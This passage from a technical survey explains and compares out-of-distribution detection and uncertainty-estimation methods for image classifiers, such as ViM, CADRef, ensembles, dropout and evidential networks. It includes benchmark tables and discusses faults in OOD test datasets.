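3. Multiply the length of *r* by a constant α to get a "virtual logit". *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives α as the average maximum logit divided by the average length of the remainder, both measured on ID data.
4. Append the virtual logit to the real ones and apply the softmax. The probability of this extra class is the score, and a high value indicates OOD.

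If the average maximum logit is 6 and the average remainder has length 2, then α is 3. Suppose three inputs all have logits of (6, 1, 0) but remainders of length 1, 2 and 3. MSP and energy each give all three the same score, while ViM scores them at 5%, 50% and 95%. The middle input has average values, and α is defined so that such inputs score close to one half. A gate equal to one minus the score would therefore roughly halve the influence of typical training images. The log odds of the ViM score are α‖*r*‖ + E, where E is the energy, so ViM ranks inputs by energy plus a penalty for the remainder.

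CADRef also combines the two sources. It begins with the relative distance between *h* and the mean μ of the predicted class:

error = ‖*h* − μ‖₁ / ‖*h*‖₁

The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The method then splits the error into a positive part, from features whose deviation from the mean has the same sign as their weight for the predicted class and so raises that class's logit, and a negative part, from the remaining features. On a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, with photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the negative part alone had an AUROC of 86%, compared with 72% for the positive part. The positive parts of ID and OOD inputs overlapped heavily when the logits were high.

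CADRef therefore divides the positive part by the input's own negative energy, which tends to be higher for in-distribution inputs, and the negative part by the average negative energy of the training images. It then adds the two results and flips the sign to get the score. In the DenseNet example, the scaling raised the positive part's AUROC from 72% to 89%, about the same as the full score's AUROC.

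Ling and colleagues compared detectors on seven ImageNet classifiers and six OOD datasets. The last two columns are averages over all seven.

| Score | AUROC, ResNet | AUROC, vision transformer | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.1% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| ASH-S | 90.1% | 18.1% | 54.3% | 71.6% |
| ViM | 84.0% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
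| CADRef | 89.2% | 86.9% | 88.2% | 50.3% |

ASH-S, which prunes and rescales activations, was the best method on the ResNet but did far worse than chance on the transformer. CADRef's main advantage is that it never failed this badly, though it still accepted half of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

Adding the logits helps only if they contain some signal. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately hard set of images, energy was no better than chance, and including it lowered CADRef's result to 75%, from 78% for the unsplit error, which doesn't use the logits. On NINCO, another hard set, energy reached 72%, and including it raised the result from 84% to 85%. ViM gained much more from the logits on NINCO, reaching 82%, compared with 70% for the remainder alone.

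### GradPCA

Seleznova and colleagues' detector, GradPCA, replaces the feature vector with a gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a small change in each weight. In a well-trained classifier, gradients are strongly correlated for images of the same class and weakly correlated across classes. The gradients of familiar inputs therefore lie close to a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes.

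To find this subspace, GradPCA averages the gradients of the training images in each class, subtracts the overall mean, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions of greatest variation. Because it uses class averages, 100 classes require the eigenvectors of only a 100 × 100 matrix, whereas the full covariance matrix would have a row for every weight. A new input's score is the length of its centred gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the length of the whole centred gradient. If the component inside the subspace has length 4 and the component outside it has length 3, the whole gradient has length 5 and the score is 0.8.

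GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six combinations of dataset and classifier. It ranked near the top in nearly every setting, while many detectors that did well in one setting failed in another. With the pre-trained CIFAR-100 classifier, it reached 94.0%, slightly behind the best detector at 95.4%. With a pre-trained ImageNet classifier, it reached 82.1%, against 74.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 67.6% for energy, but its FPR95 was 66%. With the classifier trained only on ImageNet, it reached 90.2%, behind a weight-pruning method at 91.7%.

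### Vision-language models

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. It can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification). The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP compares the image with each prompt by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies a softmax.

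Maximum concept matching (MCM) takes the largest softmax probability but leaves out the factor of 100. Without it, the softmax is almost linear because cosine similarities differ so little, much as in ODIN at a high temperature. If the aeroplane above the lake has similarities of 0.22 to the waterbird prompt and 0.20 to the landbird prompt, the usual scaling gives "waterbird" 88% and MCM gives it 50.5%. A real waterbird with similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 would score only 52% under MCM, so its scores need the same rescaling as ODIN's before a gate can use them.

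The probabilities of the two birds still have to sum to one. NegLabel removes this restriction by adding unrelated labels, words from a large dictionary that are as dissimilar as possible from the class names. If "aircraft" is one of the added labels and its similarity to the image is 0.29, the two birds together get only 0.1% of the probability at CLIP's usual scaling. ZOC, an earlier method, generates candidate words from the image.

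*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods beyond the everyday photographs for which CLIP works best. On ImageNet, NegLabel detected near-OOD images better than MCM, with an AUROC of 73% against 69%. It did worse than MCM on satellite images (66% against 72%) and textures (55% against 62%). NegLabel depends on how well CLIP can match the extra labels to the image.

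COOkeD combines three classifiers: an ordinary one trained on the ID dataset, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe, which is a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. It averages their class probabilities with equal weights and uses the entropy of the average as the OOD score. Averaging before computing the score means that disagreement between the classifiers can raise it. If one classifier gives "waterbird" 95% and another gives "landbird" 95%, their average is an even split, which has the maximum entropy of one bit. Averaging their separate confidences would give 95% and hide the disagreement, and this was the worst of the options Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried.

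The next table gives near-OOD AUROCs for one set of models, using the largest averaged probability as the score.

| ID dataset | Trained classifier | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong training labels | 71.6% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| Satellite images | 94.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% | 94.3% |
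| Textures | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |

The COOkeD ensemble was better at detection than any of its members on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On satellite images and textures, the probe alone did better, because the ensemble weights its members equally and a weak one can worsen the combined result. COOkeD also improves classification accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 77%, against 75% for its best member. When the test set included corrupted and restyled images, it reached 65%, against 49% for the trained classifier.

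On the standard ImageNet benchmark, some detectors that use only the trained classifier still ranked above a COOkeD ensemble with a medium-sized CLIP model. Comparisons between the two approaches are also uneven, because CLIP learned from a vast range of captioned images and may well have seen the supposedly unknown classes.

### Differences that the features discard

If a network gives two inputs the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both, whatever distance it uses. Seleznova and colleagues prove a version of this for detectors based on subspaces. An input whose features lie partly outside the subspace of the ID features is guaranteed to be OOD, provided the feature map is continuous there. But if the ID features span every direction the network can produce, such a detector detects no OOD inputs. They consider the logits unsuitable because the training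 classes together span every direction.

Classifier training doesn't require the network to keep input differences that don't help tell its classes apart, as with the bird classifier that relies on the background. Attackers can make the problem worse by crafting OOD inputs whose hidden features resemble those of familiar inputs.

Earlier layers, gradients and separately trained models such as CLIP each preserve different information, which is the best reason to combine them. However, combining them can't recover differences that all of them discard. For example, zero-shot CLIP separates unseen textures from familiar ones only slightly better than chance, so it would add little to a texture classifier that had discarded the same differences.

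## Estimating the model's uncertainty

Most of the detectors described so far score an input with one fixed network. Retraining that network from different random starting weights would give nearly the same predictions on familiar images but might give quite different predictions on unfamiliar ones. Some methods use this variation to measure how little the model has learned about an input. Others train a single network to estimate its own uncertainty.

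### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If experts disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a waterbird, further training can't make its label predictable.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that makes nearly even predictions for two photographs. The first photograph's true label is equally likely to be cat or dog, and the classifier gives each 50%. The second certainly shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. The predictions have almost the same entropy, 1.00 and 0.99 bits. A perfect model couldn't improve on the first prediction, but it would cut the expected loss on the second from 0.86 bits to zero.

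A detector that responds to aleatoric uncertainty will flag familiar but ambiguous inputs. A gate has another reason to ignore aleatoric uncertainty, because an accurate 50% prediction already expresses the ambiguity, and lowering its weight may count the same doubt twice. A lower weight still makes sense if the fallback has better evidence, such as a second camera. The bird classifier's 95% prediction for the aeroplane doesn't reflect how unfamiliar the input is, so the gate needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

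### Splitting the entropy

Suppose M models each give a list of class probabilities pₘ for the same input, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The mean entropy of the individual models' predictions estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction leaves I, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty. I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the right model would reduce the uncertainty about the label. It is zero only when all the models give identical probabilities.

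| Predictions of two models | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Disagreement (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 1 bit and a gate equal to one minus the total entropy would close completely. A gate equal to one minus the disagreement would give a weight of 0.47 when the models contradict each other and 1 when they agree that the image is ambiguous. The main danger is in the last row, where both models give the aeroplane a 95% probability of being a waterbird. Their disagreement is zero, so the gate stays fully open.

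*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes measures based on this split as the most commonly used, but notes that they have been criticized for lacking some properties that such measures should have. In *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tried a measure of disagreement based on classification errors instead of entropy. It is zero whenever all the models pick the same class, so probabilities of 90% and 60% for "waterbird" count as full agreement. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, switching to this measure cut the AUROC of an ensemble from 90% to 80%, and that of Monte Carlo dropout from 84% to 61%.

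### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each step. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on and so gets many slightly different networks out of one:

1. Train a network with dropout, for instance with a 10% chance of zeroing each activation.
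2. Run the new image through it 20 times, with a fresh random selection of zeros each time.
3. Average the 20 lists of probabilities to get the prediction.
4. Subtract the mean entropy of the 20 lists from the entropy of their average to get the disagreement.

The usual justification is Bayesian. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data, and each run with dropout acts as a rough sample from the plausible ones. But the samples all come from one trained network, so they tend to resemble each other. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this correlation as a drawback of the method, along with sensitivity to the dropout rate and a tendency to underestimate uncertainty on OOD inputs.

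*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared dropout with separately trained networks on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was almost the same, at 57.8% and 57.5%, but the dropout samples disagreed half as much (0.088 against 0.176 on the paper's measure). The dropout samples disagreed less on clean images (0.022), so their disagreement gives some indication of distribution shift.

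Applying dropout only just before the last layer takes much less computation, because the rest of the network has to run only once. But all the dropout samples for an input share one feature vector *h*, so if the aeroplane's *h* resembles a waterbird's, there is little to make their predictions differ. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than full dropout on both shifted and OOD data.

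### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The system runs each input through every network, averages the probabilities and computes the disagreement as before. Training pushes the networks to agree on images like those in the training set, but their predictions on other images depend more on random factors in training, such as the starting weights.

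Ensemble members can still agree on an OOD input. If every bird network has learned to rely on the background, they will all classify the aeroplane above the lake as a waterbird. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks also applies to each member, so the members' mean entropy approaches zero far from the training data. If the members predict different classes there, nearly all of the total entropy comes from their disagreement, which is what a detector needs, but if they predict the same class, the ensemble is as overconfident as any one of them.

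Ovadia and colleagues found that most of an ensemble's benefit came from its first five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. They also found that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong shifts, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from the ensemble's greater size.

### Single networks that preserve distances

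DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) and SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) need only one pass through one network. Like the Mahalanobis score, they rely on how far a feature vector lies from those of the training images. Unlike it, they also constrain the network during training, because an ordinary classifier can distort distances in two harmful ways. It may map an aeroplane and a waterbird to almost the same feature vector, or it may exaggerate a trivial difference, so that a familiar bird in slightly unusual light lands far from all the others. The constraint limits both kinds of distortion:

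*a* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖, with *a* greater than zero

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small differences from growing too much.

Residual networks offer a convenient way to preserve distances between inputs. Each block adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input *x*. Spectral normalisation rescales the weight matrices in the block to limit how much they can stretch the difference between two inputs. If *g* multiplies distances by at most *c*, and *c* is below 1, two inputs at distance *d* leave the block between (1 − *c*)*d* and (1 + *c*)*d* apart. With *c* = 0.5, the block can't shrink a distance by more than half. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since eight such blocks could reduce a distance to 0.4% of its original value. It also applies to pixel-wise distances between images, which are a poor guide to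 meaning. Two photographs of the same mallard, one shifted slightly, can differ in more pixels than two pictures of different birds against the same sky.

After training, DDU fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class. A low density under all of these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities estimates aleatoric uncertainty. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as the feature vector *h* moves away from the training features. It can then divide the logits by a factor that grows with this variance. For logits of 4 and 1, a factor of 3 reduces the larger probability from 95% to 73%. Larger factors bring the prediction closer to an even split between the classes, so the classifier itself down-weights inputs with high variance.

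### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes how this output replaces the softmax. In the standard version, the network produces non-negative evidence eₖ for each of K classes. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and their sum is S. The predicted probability of class *k* is αₖ/S, and the epistemic uncertainty is *u* = K/S.

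| Evidence for waterbird, landbird | Dirichlet parameters | Probability of waterbird | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 0 | 19, 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 9, 9 | 10, 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A classifier can give a probability of 50% both to an ambiguous bird, where it has plenty of evidence for both classes, and to a completely unfamiliar object, where it has none. The uncertainty *u* lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − *u* could serve directly as a gate.

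Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that training generally can't produce the right amounts of evidence. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises their theorems. Training labels show at most how often each class occurs among similar images. If 95% of such images are waterbirds, the parameters (19, 1) and (190, 10) both give the correct probability, although the second pair implies eleven times as much evidence (198 units against 18).

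Some evidential losses depend only on the average prediction, so they can't distinguish a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (19, 1) from one with parameters (190, 10). The losses more common in classification average the error over the whole Dirichlet distribution, which favours certainty. If 95% of the labels belong to the first class, the expected cross-entropy is 0.227 for (19, 1) and 0.201 for (190, 10), in natural logarithms. It approaches its minimum of 0.199 as the distribution shrinks to a single point, so without an additional penalty the best solution has no epistemic uncertainty. If the developer adds a penalty, the amount of uncertainty depends on how heavily it is weighted. And if the training set contains no aeroplanes, the loss doesn't directly restrict the evidence the model outputs for an image of one.

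Newer work that cites these criticisms continues to develop the approach. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats it from a Bayesian perspective, and *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a simplified framework that includes the ordinary softmax classifier. One possible defence of the approach is that a gate only needs more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, not the correct absolute amount, because a later step can adjust the scale. Jürgens and colleagues also describe the uncertainty as relative rather than absolute.

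Experiments give this defence mixed support. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty people. Under log loss, the evidential network was the best at ranking images by avoidable error, the error beyond what disagreement among the labellers makes inevitable. But it also had the highest avoidable error on the images it accepted, and under a squared-error loss it came thirteenth at ranking images. On a dataset of faces, they left out the usual penalty because any positive weight on it made the network predict every age with equal probability. Evidential networks also did badly at detecting OOD inputs in the larger comparison below.

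### Calibration under shift

Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If predictions made with about 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the gap is about 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error is the average gap across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured how this error changes as the data shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths, producing 80 distorted versions each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift increased. The table gives the median calibration error over the 80 versions, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

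| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data, worked well for small shifts, but its error grew considerably with larger ones. Ensembles held up best on both datasets but were far from sufficient in a harder test on bacterial DNA, where the classifier received sequences from both known and unknown classes. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on predictions with at least 90% confidence.

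Artificial distortions may not represent the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different mammography scanner or photographs from a new location. Ensembling improved calibration on both shifted and ID test data. Ensembles of three classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models gave the best results overall. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it after averaging was better on ID data. The study didn't include Bayesian methods, so it doesn't show how dropout or SNGP would have done on the same shifts.

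Ensembles are also poorly calibrated under severe shift. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports calibration errors of 21% for a deep ensemble and 25% for Monte Carlo dropout on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Dropout's error was only 2% on clean images.

### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Calibration has no clear meaning for the aeroplane, since neither available class is correct. For such inputs, the relevant test is whether the model's uncertainty is higher than on familiar ones. Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the table gives AUROCs for the methods described here. "Near" and "far" refer to the OOD datasets.

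| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Evidential network | 86.1% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 74.3% |

The deep ensemble was the only one of these methods to beat the single network in all four columns, but its lead on near-OOD ImageNet images was less than one point. A single network with temperature scaling did slightly better there, at 78.8%. Dropout and SNGP were worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 and at best about equal to it on ImageNet. The strongest method on CIFAR-10 also used an ensemble but represented its predictions as a set of possible distributions instead of averaging them. It reached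 91.8% on near-OOD and 95.2% on far-OOD images.

DDU nearly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but scored almost ten points below the single network on near-OOD ImageNet images. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Hofman and colleagues also started from already trained ImageNet weights, so the network may have discarded useful differences before the distance constraint took effect. Either could explain the drop, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

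### Cost per prediction

The next table compares typical versions of each method. Dropout uses 20 samples and the ensemble has five members, the same numbers Paplhám and colleagues used. A pass is one run of the whole network.

| Method | Networks to train and store | Passes per image | Additional work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 | None |
| Last-layer dropout | 1 | 1 | 19 more runs of the last layer |
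| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | None |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | Variance of the Gaussian process |
| DDU | 1 | 1 | Density under each class's Gaussian |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | None |

Dropout takes little compute to train but needs four times as much compute per prediction as this ensemble. Using fewer samples narrows the gap, and Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond five. An ensemble mainly adds training time and memory use. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, an ImageNet ensemble took about 25 hours to train and a single network about 3. DDU adds little computation for ten classes, but full covariance matrices for 1,000 classes with 2,048 features would contain about 4 billion numbers.

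An ensemble's members can share their early layers to save most of the extra computation, but their predictions may then be too similar to disagree. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues measured an AUROC of 50% for such an ensemble, which is no better than chance. Paplhám and colleagues, using the same software library, measured 82%.

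## How well detectors work, and whether they measure the right thing

### The OpenOOD benchmark

A detector's results depend heavily on the test data, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent choice of test data in more than 100 recent papers. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, pairs each ID dataset with fixed near-OOD and far-OOD groups.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
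| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, and a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, textures, OpenImage-O |

The usual 1,000 ImageNet classes are part of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. SSB-hard uses 980 of the other classes, and OpenImage-O comes from a separate collection of general photographs. OpenOOD provides OOD images for tuning detectors' settings, and the classes in those images don't appear in the test. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, had tuned ODIN on images from each test dataset.

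These are AUROCs for some of the detectors described earlier, with classifiers trained only on the ID dataset:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
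| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No detector is best on every dataset. Of these detectors, ASH does best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD ImageNet images, it beats MSP by only about two points. Changing how the classifier was trained helped more. Training with AugMix raised ASH's score from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest near-OOD result on ImageNet in the benchmark. AugMix trains on randomly altered copies of the images and was not designed for OOD detection.

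The newer comparisons by Seleznova and colleagues (2025) and Hofman and colleagues (2026) haven't produced a clear overall winner either.

OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum setting, which adds shifted images of known classes to the in-distribution test data. For ImageNet, these are corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. A good detector should accept all of these images and still reject new classes. In this setting, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76% to 61% for MSP.

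Adding the shifted images to the ID set also lowered the classifier's accuracy on that set from 76% to 54%, so its accuracy on the shifted images alone must have been below 54%. A gate would often be right to down-weight those predictions, even though the benchmark counts that as an error.

### Faults in the test images

Tests of OOD detection assume that the OOD images show none of the classifier's classes. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of twelve datasets used with ImageNet. An ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the images from one scene dataset, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from the texture dataset, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist plants. Some categories overlap with ImageNet classes by definition, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images contain an object from an ImageNet class by accident. For example, the texture dataset's "striped"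 category often shows zebras.

These mislabelled images limit the scores detectors can achieve. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly OOD image below every ID image, and treats the mislabelled 41.6% of SSB-hard like any other ID images. It would rank a mislabelled image below an ID test image only half the time, so its AUROC would be 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%. Its FPR95 would be about 40%.

Mislabelled images can also make a better classifier look worse. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of some oranges, which are. A vision transformer confidently identified the oranges, so the test counted the image as a missed OOD input. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted the image as successfully detected. In a dataset of animals, plants and fungi, 57% of the sampled images contained an ImageNet class.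 Removing those images lowered the transformer's FPR95 by about 26 points with MSP and 33 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so they had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP.

*In or Out?* proposes NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, all checked by hand. The Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K performed best on NINCO, but it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, which resemble the known class "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble bagels. The relative Mahalanobis distance was more dependable across classifiers.

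The paper also tests detectors on simple synthetic images. With a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none. A gate based on the Mahalanobis distance or ViM could therefore let through blank images from a failed camera.

When OOD images come from a different source than the known classes, a detector may respond to differences in style rather than to the new classes. To address this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a dataset of 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with the 1,000 known classes. They removed overlapping and visually ambiguous categories by hand. On OpenImage-O, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points of AUROC and a version of ASH beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only matched MSP, ASH was slightly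 worse, and none of the nine detectors beat MSP by as much as one point.

They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a detector should perform at chance. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to score blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID. Their scores therefore seem to depend partly on simple image properties and the network's architecture.

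The two datasets support different conclusions about feature-based scores. *In or Out?* concludes that many detectors work better than researchers had thought, while Yang and colleagues find almost no benefit over MSP. The choice of classifier probably explains part of the difference. The strong NINCO results came from transformers with broad pre-training, whereas Yang and colleagues used 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NINCO also draws most of its images from other sources, so differences in image style may make some of its new classes easier to detect.

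### The wrong-question argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores and cleaner test data can't solve the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Its output probabilities express uncertainty about which of those classes is correct, and its features measure how similar inputs are in a space learned to separate those classes. Neither measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

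In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%.

To see how far this problem extends, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect with the largest model they tested, a DINOv2 transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based detector, which is a little too strong because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. However, an ordinary detector wouldn't have the OOD labels that this classifier was trained on.

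Even when the features contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, a detector may not pick out the features that matter. Li and colleagues used OOD images to select the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist plants.

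Output-based scores can also mistake familiar but ambiguous images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the classifier is often unsure which label applies. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 60%.

Detectors also make the opposite error, accepting OOD inputs that the classifier confidently mislabels. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy each averaged over 60%. On the hand-checked ImageNet-OOD, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 77% to 82% with these four scores, so faulty test images can't explain all of the errors. Faulty images do weaken the evidence from another experiment, in which output-based scores were no better than chance on "striped" textures. Some of those images show zebras, so a confident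 prediction may have been correct.

In one of the language experiments, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as in-distribution at least 95% of sentence pairs written about image captions, a source outside its training data. The model clearly failed to detect the new distribution. But the possible answers are the same for both kinds of text, so if it judged the new pairs correctly, a gate should not have down-weighted them.

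### Proposed remedies and the case for the scores

Li and colleagues examine six common remedies. Combining features with logits helped on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. Larger models and broader pre-training helped, but the remaining error shrank only slowly. Li and colleagues recommend extensive pre-training to anyone who uses a classifier for detection.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when shown a chosen set of OOD images. It improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10 points. A related method adds an "unknown" class. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice.

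Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty as a detection score. With unlimited ID data, a model could become certain of its parameters even though OOD inputs would still exist. They demonstrate this with a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, which got worse at detection as the training set grew. The argument seems strongest for small models like this one, whose parameters the data eventually determine. An ensemble of large networks might keep some useful disagreement among its members.

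A simple example illustrates their objection to density models. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same curve with mean 2. A perfect model of the ID density scores values as less familiar the farther they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 86%. A rule that ranks larger values as less familiar reaches 92%, although it is a terrible model of the ID data. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, that rule's AUROC would be 8%. The best scoring rule therefore depends on where the OOD data lie.

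The best defence of these scores is that they can be useful evidence without directly measuring whether an input comes from the training distribution. Detectors separate many kinds of OOD input far better than chance, and *In or Out?* shows that faulty tests have understated how well some detectors work. This defence is strong for a system whose likely OOD inputs resemble those used to test the detector, but it gives little assurance about other inputs.

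### What a learner can know without OOD examples

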